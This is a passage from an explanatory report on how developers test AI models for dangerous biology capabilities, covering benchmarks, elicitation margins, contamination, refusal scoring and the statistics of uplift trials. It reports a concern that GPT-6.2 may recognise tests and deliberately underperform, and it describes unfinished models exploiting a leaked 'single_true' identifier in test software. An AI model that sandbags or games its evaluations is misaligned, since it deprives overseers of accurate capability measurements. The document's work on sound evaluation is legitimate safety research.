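They also assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. An attacker who learns from each answer will break that assumption. In the experiments, the number of requests grew by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but this is hard to check because it would take an enormous number of requests.

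### Allowing for better methods later

Even an excellent evaluation can measure only the performance that the elicitation methods available at the time bring out. A developer can add a margin to allow for better methods, but has to estimate how quickly they will improve. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test where a score of 50% would require more safeguards, and better elicitation multiplies its odds of success by 1.5 every six months. Its score would be about 39% after six months, 49% after a year and 59% after 18 months. It would reach the threshold in just over a year, without anyone training a new model from scratch.

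A company that hosts its model can test it again every few months and add safeguards in time. It can't do that for published weights, so an open release needs a larger margin from the start.

Developers can't run a full evaluation continuously, so some already use a margin. They set a warning threshold below the real one, which leaves time to prepare safeguards before a later model reaches the real threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes margins measured in months or in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. A margin that covers only the wait until the next evaluation can be too small if elicitation improves before then.

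*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, also recommends cautious thresholds. It acknowledges that better training examples might have produced a higher score. It asks developers to document their elicitation and to give independent reviewers that record and transcripts of individual runs. Developers could also use these records to repeat an old test with a new technique and measure how much elicitation has improved, which would be better than guessing when they set the next margin.

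## Testing the model alone on questions and tasks

Most dangerous-capability tests involve no human user. An evaluator runs the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring, and compares its score with experts' scores. This takes hours or days, while a trial with people takes months, so a developer can repeat the test for every new version. The test can show that a model lacks something an attacker would need from it, or that the model is capable enough to justify a trial with people. It can't measure uplift, because there is no user whose results could improve.

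### What a pass and a failure prove

When a harmful project requires a model to complete several steps, the model's chance of completing the project can't be higher than its chance of completing the step it is worst at. If it gets one necessary step right 5% of the time, it will complete the project at most 5% of the time. Raising that step to 95% would leave the chance of completing the project anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how well the model does the other steps.

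This is why evaluators often begin with easy prerequisites. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose 95% of models with the ability pass an easy test, but so do 60% of models without it. A pass then raises the estimate only to 28%, while a failure lowers it to 3%. On a hard test, a pass changes the estimate more than a failure does. If half of the models with the ability pass it and only 2% of the others do, a pass raises the estimate to 86% and a failure lowers it only to 11%.

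The 3% figure is only as reliable as its assumptions. The model must have failed because it lacks the ability, not because it refused or was poorly elicited. The attacker must also need the model for that step, since the failure rules out very little if the attacker can already do the step or learn it from a textbook. Tests that people find easy can also be hard for a model, so failing one doesn't guarantee that the model will fail at everything people find harder.

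### From multiple choice to work with tools

| Kind of test | What a high score supports | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model can recognise correct statements about the subject | Near chance, the model probably lacks much of the basic knowledge |
| Troubleshooting questions | It can find the likely cause of a failure that somebody has described to it | It would be a poor adviser to someone whose experiment has gone wrong |
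| Long written answers | It can put together a whole procedure that graders accept | It can't write the procedure in one go, though it may answer questions about each part |
| Tasks with tools | It can do that piece of computer work without help | It can't do the work alone, though a skilled user might finish it with the model's help |

Multiple-choice tests are popular because a computer can mark them, but they show the model the correct answer among the options, and a real user has no such list to give it. LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions in eight categories from the research organisation FutureHouse, was an early attempt to test something closer to laboratory work. Rodriques (2024) explained in *LAB-Bench* that most science tests of the time measured knowledge, while FutureHouse wanted to measure whether models could do the tasks that make up research.

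Each question in ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added. The model reads the procedure and a description of the failed result, then has to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of these questions so that the model has to write the fix itself, which is harder and more realistic.

Having experts grade written answers is slow and expensive, so RAND built an automated grader that scores a model's instructions for common laboratory procedures against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that the grader matched human experts in early results, though RAND wants a more rigorous study before anyone relies on it. The order of steps is difficult to capture in a rubric, and an answer can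 contain every required point but still fail because two of them are in the wrong order.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test comes from SecureBio. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model that September, describes how it works. Virologists who had doctorates, or were working towards them, wrote and reviewed 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

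SecureBio wanted questions that a web search would not answer, so the writers drew on practical problems that virologists learn to recognise by working in a laboratory. The results suggest that they succeeded, because 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities even though they could use the internet.

That figure makes the experts look worse than they are, because the scoring is so strict. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 78% of single statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 91% correctly would score about 56%. The scoring is strict to limit lucky guesses. Someone guessing at random on six statements would get the whole question right about once in 64 attempts, compared with once in four on an ordinary multiple-choice question.

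In SecureBio's preprint of April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on this and SecureBio's other knowledge tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in September. With 322 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the last two scores are hardly distinguishable.

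A score of this kind is good evidence that the model can diagnose a written laboratory problem better than most virologists, but weaker evidence about what a novice would gain. A specialist wrote each description, chose which details to include and listed the possible answers. A novice whose experiment has failed may not notice the detail that matters, and so can't tell the model about it.

### Current results

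OpenAI uses the Virology Capabilities Test as one of four tests for its High threshold in biology and chemistry. In three of them, it compares the model with an expert who scored higher than about 80% of the experts tested. In the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it compares the model's score with the score the experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

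| Test | Questions | Expert comparison | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA without answer options | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, short answers | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

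TroubleshootingBench consists of procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps substantially. Astra beat the expert comparison on these private procedures but fell short of it on the published ones in ProtocolQA. One would expect the opposite if it were mainly repeating its training text. Part of the reason may be that biologists presumably find common published procedures easier, which would raise the expert score on ProtocolQA. The comparisons are also rough, because the expert figures come from only nineteen people for ProtocolQA and twelve for TroubleshootingBench. The TroubleshootingBench figure is an 80th percentile, so it depends on the scores of two or three people.

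Later scores have not kept rising. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored slightly lower on the tests for the High threshold and slightly higher overall on those for the Critical one. He worries that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

### Giving the model work to do

In a February 2026 RAND study, eight agents (models connected to software that lets them take actions) designed harmless DNA segments, operated a benchtop DNA synthesiser and wrote laboratory procedures. Performance varied, but every agent produced a biologically coherent design in at least some attempts, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the study, *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026). This shows that the agents can produce such designs, but not how often a user would receive a usable one or whether the user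 could recognise it.

Another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested a prerequisite for biological design. It asked seven agents to choose and start up specialised biological design software, which normally takes deep expertise, and they managed these first steps. An agent that couldn't start the software would have been unlikely to design anything with it. The agents' success shows only that their design abilities are worth testing directly, which Lee and colleagues recommend.

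SecureBio's ABC-Bench compares AI agents with biologists who have doctorates and some programming experience on separate tasks involved in assembling viral DNA. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on tasks with well-documented procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity, and the agents could not complete the whole sequence of tasks.

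Real experiments are also messier than most test questions. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier benchmarks relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work. The company reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but says models still fall short in some areas. An attacker's laboratory would also produce messy data, so a model that can read only tidy figures would be of limited use there.

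A model that knows the facts may also not know what to do next. The start-up Gamow Labs tested this with LabBench, which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. The company took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and scored their proposed next step against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18%.

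The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. The low scores are therefore reassuring about agents working alone and about novices who couldn't supply the hint, but much less so about an expert who could. The study is small, with one run per task, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the best one available.

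### Leaks and clues

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would get a share s of the rest right, its score is

observed score = c + (1 − c) × s

A model that scores 60% after memorising the answers to a quarter of the questions would score only about 47% on new ones. The memorised share is seldom known, so keeping the questions private works better than adjusting the score. OpenAI never published the tacit-knowledge test it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

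Clues can also leak from the software around a test. In one OpenAI test, the model received five candidate proteins and had to identify those that would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out because an identifier in the test software contained the phrase "single_true". A model that knew this could pick one protein at random and be right 20% of the time, two-thirds of the 30% that OpenAI had used as its warning level. OpenAI found the clue by reading transcripts of the model's work. The finished model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0%, and OpenAI has retired the test.

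### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models already do so well on it that it can't measure further improvement. This can happen before scores get near 100%, because some answer keys contain errors and some questions have no agreed answer. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* lists MMLU-Bio, WMDP-Bio and PubMedQA as showing signs of saturation. OpenAI believes that its tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be close, and is considering retiring both.

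Models can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, where GPT-6 Astra has covered about 43% of the distance between the experts' average and a perfect score. But the best models already outscore every expert who took it, so there are no higher human scores to compare further gains with. SecureBio's World-Class Bio covers more obscure material, with open questions about biology that only a handful of specialists in the world know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

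A saturated test, one that every large model passes, can still show that a small or heavily filtered model lacks the ability it tests. But it can't measure how far the strongest models exceed that level.

### Refusals scored as ignorance

GPT-6 Astra's result on tacit knowledge shows how much refusals can matter. The model got 38 of the 60 questions right, a raw score of 63.3%. When OpenAI counted all refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 questions. The model therefore seems to have refused or evaded about 16 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. The experts' score of 80% is above the raw score but below the 86% and 90%.

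Counting every refusal as correct gives the highest score a model could have achieved had it answered every question. This is a sensible precaution, but it becomes less informative as models refuse more. A model that refused every question would score 0% if refusals counted as wrong and 100% if they counted as correct. OpenAI attributes most of the apparent jump in some of Astra's adjusted scores to safety training, because Astra refused more than earlier models did.

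Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this guesswork. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol a task about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The version intended for release refused, but the helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, using a method that would be inconvenient in practice.

Failing an easy prerequisite is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the evaluator mistakes refusals for failures. In the invented example, failing the prerequisite lowered the estimate from 20% to 3%. If models refuse half the time whether or not they have the ability, and the evaluator scores each refusal as a failure, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 16%.

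### When the proxy leaves out the hard step

Evaluators choose proxy tasks based on what they think is hard for someone trying to cause harm. OpenAI suspects that practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices, so all four of its tests for the High threshold concern laboratory procedures. If the main obstacle were getting materials or avoiding detection, a model could pass all four tests without bringing a novice much closer to causing harm.

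The opposite error, in which a model does badly on the proxy but can do well on the step that matters, is more dangerous. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold, the model has to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein, SHP2, affect its function. It receives measurements for about half of 411 altered versions and predicts the rest. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. Astra scored 0.40, below the warning level of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

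OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that can't do it probably can't design something new either. This is the prerequisite argument again, and it holds only if design depends on this kind of prediction. A model that designed by trial and error, using laboratory results instead of its own predictions, might not need this ability.

### When nobody has a safe answer key

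All these tests depend on somebody knowing the right answers, which is a problem for the most worrying knowledge, such as an unpublished way to cause harm. If an expert knows the answer, writing it into an answer key creates a dangerous document that someone could steal. If no expert knows it, a grader can't tell a real discovery from fluent nonsense, and the experiment that would settle the matter may be too dangerous to run.

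Grading errors are serious here because sound ideas are rare. A grader who accepts even a small share of the unsound ideas will accept more unsound ideas than sound ones, and the developer could then greatly overestimate the danger. A user searching many samples for one right answer has the same problem. A grader who dismisses anything unfamiliar could instead lead the developer to underestimate the danger.

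One way round the problem is to use harmless experiments whose results are still private. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results. The model can't have memorised these, and the answer key is safe to store because the experiments are harmless. But the sample is small enough for luck to matter, since someone who answered 21 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 19% of the time. The supply of private results also shrinks as the academics publish them.

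Evaluators can also ask about facts that can be checked without relying on judgement. For BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of data analysis in biology, specialists wrote 99 questions about real data sets, such as which organ a sample came from or which gene a researcher had switched off. The answers come from the records of the experiments, so they can be reliable even if no expert can work them out from the data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, experts solved 76 of the questions and failed on the other 23. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 83% on the questions experts solved and 30% on the rest.

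The model made five attempts at each question. On the questions that experts could solve, it nearly always succeeded on all five attempts or none. When it solved one of the other questions, it usually did so on only one or two attempts, which suggests luck more than a dependable method.

The most direct approach is to have trusted experts look for dangerous ideas in private. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a helpful-only version in a secure environment and try to draw out sensitive, non-public information. OpenAI did not publish the details because they could point people towards harm. Overall, the experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

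That verdict is useful, but outsiders can't check it. Its scope is also narrow, because the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who has no specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about what a specialist could get by steering the model through a long discussion, and a specialist is closer to the user described in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

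### What developers leave out of their reports

Readers of a system card can judge a score only if they know how the developer produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* was written because many reports gave outsiders too little information to vouch for the tests. Its 28 criteria, grouped into six categories, cover topics including the threat a test is meant to represent, scoring, elicitation, the human comparison and how the developer interpreted the result. Developers can use it as a checklist, and it includes examples of good reporting.

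*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied these criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the spring of 2025, before the standard existed. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. All three were weak on example questions and on a full list of test conditions.

A reader needs an example question to judge whether "troubleshooting" means diagnosing a subtle failure or spotting an obvious mistake. The reader also needs to know the test conditions, because a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers made little effort to elicit it. Some of the missing detail is hazardous, but a developer can usually publish a harmless question of the same type, and reporting the number of attempts or the tools available reveals nothing hazardous.

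By these standards, the card for GPT-6 Astra is good on scoring and human comparisons, because it gives the number of questions, the number of experts, the warning levels and both versions of each score. It is vaguer about elicitation for the tests of the High threshold, where OpenAI describes "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant" and warns that the results are a lower bound. Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA, the only one of the four tests on which it stayed below the experts, and a reader can't tell from this description how much higher a score a more determined tester might have got.

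## Designing a trial that measures what users gain

To measure uplift, an evaluator needs two groups of people who differ only in whether they have the model. An uplift trial therefore assigns people at random to a treatment arm, which works with the model, or a control arm, which works without it. If people chose their own arm, those who chose the model might also be more motivated or more comfortable with computers. In a large enough trial, random assignment spreads talent and persistence about evenly between the arms, so the difference in success rates is a fair estimate of p1 − p0.

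The designers have to decide whom to recruit, what task to set, which tools the control arm gets, how much practice people have with the model, what counts as success, who judges it and how to analyse the results. They should write these decisions down before they see any data, because someone who already knows the results can nearly always find a reason to treat the one outcome that matched their hopes as the important one.

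In the summer of 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running one. They published the report through RAND in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and revised it in May as *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of them at least partly about misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the trials that developers run in private are poorly represented.

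### Choosing the participants

Trial designers can't recruit terrorists, so they look for people who resemble the feared user in the ways that affect success. If a threshold concerns people with an undergraduate science degree, science graduates are the obvious choice. Often the best match is too expensive. One interviewee who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. External validity is the extent to which a trial's results apply to the people and conditions of real concern.

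Participants' motivation is harder to match to an attacker's than their education. An attacker may work for months for a cause, while a student paid by the hour stops at the end of the workday. Paying participants for success narrows this gap, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives those in the control arm a reason to cheat.

An average result can hide large gains among a few participants. If a model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, it may have helped everyone slightly, or it may have taken one person in 20 from certain failure to certain success. The second case matters more because a violent group would try to recruit that person. Designers can test participants' skills beforehand, randomise separately within each skill level and report results by level, though each level then needs enough participants for a reliable result.

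### The task

Participants work on a proxy task. Construct validity is the degree to which the task, the tools and the measure of success match what the claim is about. It is weak if, for example, the claim is about producing a weapon but the task is to write an essay about laboratory methods.

Most harmful projects can follow several routes, and a trial can usually cover only one. One of the interviewees warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The same interviewee suggested asking subject experts and decision-makers, before the trial starts, how good a stand-in the task is and what they would conclude from each possible result. This takes little effort and makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

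A trial with a fixed task may also understate what a model adds, because people who have a model change what they do. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compares the uplift on "old tasks" (those a person would do in a typical day before AI) with the uplift on "new tasks" (those the person does with AI available). In a hypothetical example, a researcher used to spend six hours a day on experiments and two on data analysis. AI makes her analysis four times as fast and her experiments no faster. Her old day's work now takes 6.5 hours, an uplift of about 1.2-fold. But because analysis is now faster, she chooses to spend four hours on each. Without AI, that work would take 20 hours, so the uplift is 2.5-fold. METR argues that the uplift in the value of her work should lie between the two.

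An attacker might plan around a model's strengths. Designers can allow for this by setting a goal and letting participants choose how to reach it, but they then have to compare people who did quite different things.

### The control arm

The control arm should have the tools that the claim uses as its baseline. In most trials, that is the internet without AI. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed gave the control arm human experts or other software instead. A control arm always includes some technology. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so a study of an assistant measures what the assistant adds to code completion. If the write-up doesn't mention the older tool, readers will misjudge the result.

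Keeping the control arm from using AI is difficult. In a drug trial, patients in the control group probably can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Researchers call it contamination when control participants do this. Information can also spill over when people from both arms share a laboratory and swap tips. Both problems threaten internal validity, which is how confidently researchers can attribute the measured difference between the arms to the model alone.

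Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI and 13.2% succeed with it, but a fifth of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment arm. The control arm's success rate is then about 7.9%, and the measured gain falls from 6.6 percentage points to 5.3.

The interviewees' remedies include laptops with restricted access, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to cheating. Some interviewees also remove participants who broke the rules. This is risky because those who cheat may be the most determined participants or the ones who were struggling, and removing them from only one arm undoes the randomisation.

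It is safer to analyse everyone in the arm they were assigned to, and then correct for the cheating in a separate estimate. In the example, the share of people using AI differs between the arms by 80 percentage points instead of 100. Dividing 5.3 by 0.8 recovers the true gain of 6.6 points. The correction assumes that those who cheated benefited as much as the treatment arm did, and that they all admitted it.

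### Practice with the model

Using a model well takes skill. An interviewee from an AI company expected that someone who had never used such a tool would gain very little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning. If most of the experienced users happen to be in the treatment arm, the designers may mistake their skill for help from the model, which undermines the trial's internal validity. The trial also lacks external validity if nobody in it has the experience an attacker would have, because the result won't apply to attackers.

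Designers can screen participants for experience with AI models, spread experienced users evenly across the arms, or give everyone in the model arm an introductory course. If they give a course, the control arm should get one of the same length on searching the internet. Otherwise the trial will measure the effect of teaching as well as the effect of the model.

How much training to give participants depends on whether the trial is meant to measure how well people use AI today or how well they would use this particular model after a few more years of practice. One interviewee drew this distinction, which study reports often leave vague. A developer deciding on a release needs to know how well people would use the model after that practice, particularly if it is about to publish the weights. Untrained participants are therefore a poor choice for that decision, even when they are typical of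 today's public.

### Keeping the model the same

A company can update a model without changing its name. One interviewee was preparing a cybersecurity study when the team's chosen model began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

If an update reaches everyone in the treatment arm at once, the comparison between the arms can remain fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product rather than of one model, which mainly damages construct validity. If some participants get the new version while others still have the old one, the treatment also differs between participants, which damages internal validity as well. Both problems are more likely in long trials, so the researchers should get the developer to guarantee that the model and its safeguards will stay fixed for the whole study.

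### Outcome, graders and analysis

Designers should name one main outcome, as close to the feared step as safety allows. If they test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even if the model has no effect. They should also decide in advance how to count people who drop out. Counting them as failures in their original arm is usually safer than leaving them out, because people may quit for reasons related to the model.

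The graders should not know which arm a piece of work came from. This is easy when a machine analyses a laboratory sample but harder with written work, because graders may recognise a chatbot's style.

Participants nearly always know which arm they are in, because they can see whether they are talking to a chatbot. People who expect AI to help may keep trying for longer, while those without it may feel disadvantaged and give up. Paskov and colleagues argue that whether this is a flaw depends on the claim the trial is meant to support. It distorts the result for someone who wants to know what the model's advice alone is worth. But a real attacker would also gain confidence from having the model, so a trial that removed this effect would leave out part of what attackers gain.

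### How many people a trial needs

A trial is too small if a real effect could easily go unnoticed. Its power is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when the model has an effect of a stated size. For two success rates, the normal approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance.

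The eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes, gives a realistic starting point. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a trial needs

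n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 318

people per arm. A common variant of the formula gives 320, so the whole trial needs about 640.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.9% | 1,090 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 100 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |

With about 76 people per arm, the laboratory trial had roughly a 28% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model had raised the success rate to about 22%. The median study in the RAND interviews was smaller, with 110 participants in total.

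The designers are not to blame for this, because the formula requires a success rate that nobody knew. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR (2026) that novices' ability was a major point of disagreement before the trial. If a fifth of the novices had succeeded unaided, 80 people per arm would have been enough to detect a doubling of that rate.

Contamination increases the number of participants needed, from about 320 per arm to about 530 if a fifth of the control arm secretly uses AI, as in the earlier example.

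### When almost nobody finishes

Even a trial with 320 people per arm would probably produce only about 21 successes in one arm and 42 in the other. The other 577 or so people would count as failures, though some may have been one step from finishing. Researchers therefore also record how far each person got. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for example, counted the segments of an experiment that each volunteer completed. This helps because more people reach the intermediate steps, and a doubling is easier to detect from a higher starting rate. Detecting a doubling from 30% takes only an eighth as many people as detecting one from 6.6%.

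Ordinal regression combines the stages into a single estimate. If T is 1 for people with the model and 0 for the others, a common version is

log odds of reaching at least stage k = aₖ + b × T

where aₖ reflects how hard stage k is and b is the effect of the model. There is only one b, so the method assumes that the model shifts the odds by the same factor at every stage.

That assumption may fail at the last stage, which matters most. Suppose 60% of the control arm and 80% of the treatment arm complete the first stage, but 7% of each finish the task. The regression may well show a benefit, even though the model didn't raise the share of people who finished. A gain at early stages still matters because a future model may help with the remaining stages, but it isn't evidence that more people can do the whole task now.

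Counting the steps on which one arm did better can also mislead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the laboratory trial, reports more success with AI on 16 of 17 steps. Sixteen or more heads in 17 tosses of a fair coin would happen about once in 7,000 tries. But the same people produced all 17 results, and someone who is careful at one step is probably careful at the next, so the steps are not independent the way coin tosses are.

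Researchers can also pool several tasks in one statistical model. The estimate for each task then uses data from the others, on the assumption that the AI model affects them similarly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a pooled Bayesian model estimated success on a "typical" task at about 1.4 times the control rate, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

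The pooled estimate uses more of the data than a count of finishers. But no participant worked on a "typical" task, and the estimate can hide a large effect on one task if the others show none. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one fixed in advance.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

A control arm without AI is becoming harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat an earlier study of software developers, it was probably missing data on the most active users of AI, because developers who expected a large benefit from AI were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. The people who do join such a study are likely to be those with the least to gain from AI.

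Trials also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Unlike a benchmark, a trial needs new participants to test another model. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti calls for a trial every six months and says the main obstacle, more than cost, is a shortage of talented people to run trials.

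Researchers can avoid the first problem by giving everyone AI and randomising which model each person uses. METR piloted this in November 2026. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Claude Fable 5.

Nobody in this design has to give up AI, so it should put off fewer of the keenest users. Participants are also less likely to guess which arm they are in, provided the software hides the model's name. A trial of this kind can often use fewer people because a running time, unlike a verdict of success or failure, shows how much better one result is than another.

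Like any comparison with an older model, this result can help a developer decide whether to pay for a full trial, but it doesn't include what the older model already added over working without AI. Researchers could in principle estimate the total gain over working without AI by multiplying the results of successive comparisons, but the uncertainty grows with each one. If each of three comparisons is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 2. The calculation also assumes that the gains would be the same for other people and other tasks. METR's pilot used only one task, so it can't show whether they would be.

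Some researchers hope to do without a control arm. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding assistant and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. This method is far cheaper than a trial, but the time without AI is another model's guess. It is also poorly suited to studying misuse, because the main concern there is often whether the person would have succeeded at all without AI.

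One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using staggered product launches, in which some customers get a model before others for reasons unrelated to their skills. This works for studies of productivity, but a developer can't use it to decide whether a model is safe to launch, because the model has to be launched before the study can begin.

### What "no significant difference" means

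A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the model has no effect. A nonsignificant result is compatible with no effect, but usually also with many other effects. Suppose five of the 76 people in each arm succeed. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from about 0.3 to 3.3, so the model could have tripled the success rate or cut it by two-thirds.

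A finding of no significant difference should change an evaluator's mind more when the trial has more statistical power. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to double novices' success rate from 6.6% or to have no effect. If a trial with 76 people per arm then finds no significant difference, the probability of a doubling falls only from 50% to about 43%. With 320 people per arm, the same finding would lower it to about 17%.

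Small trials can also overestimate the gain. If five of 76 people succeed in the control arm, about 13 have to succeed in the treatment arm for the result to be significant, which is a gain of more than 10 points. If the true gain is 6.6 points, the trial will either find no significant gain or overestimate it.

A developer that wants to show its model adds little should first state the largest gain it would regard as harmless, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the true success rate is 6.6% in both arms. The trial would then need about 390 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain that large.

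## Trials on written plans, questions and computer tasks

In most published uplift trials on misuse, participants write a plan, answer questions or try to break into a practice computer, and nobody handles anything dangerous. In the cyber trials, an attack either works or fails. In most of the others, graders score a document, so the measured gain is in the document's quality, and some of that gain could disappear when someone acts on it.

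### The early null results

The first trials with a control arm found no significant uplift. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report that a difference in viability as large as the one RAND found would arise 64% of the time by chance alone.

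The RAND study had so few teams that it could have missed a large effect. Assuming the teams were split evenly and their scores followed a bell curve, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average team with a model scored higher than about 93% of the teams without one.

OpenAI's trial, also published in 2024, had 100 participants, half experts and half students. Some used GPT-4 and the web, and others used only the web. According to Gupta and colleagues, the uplift was mild at most and not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Anthropic also found no significant uplift that year in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023 and an attacker today would have far better ones.

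### Anthropic's trials

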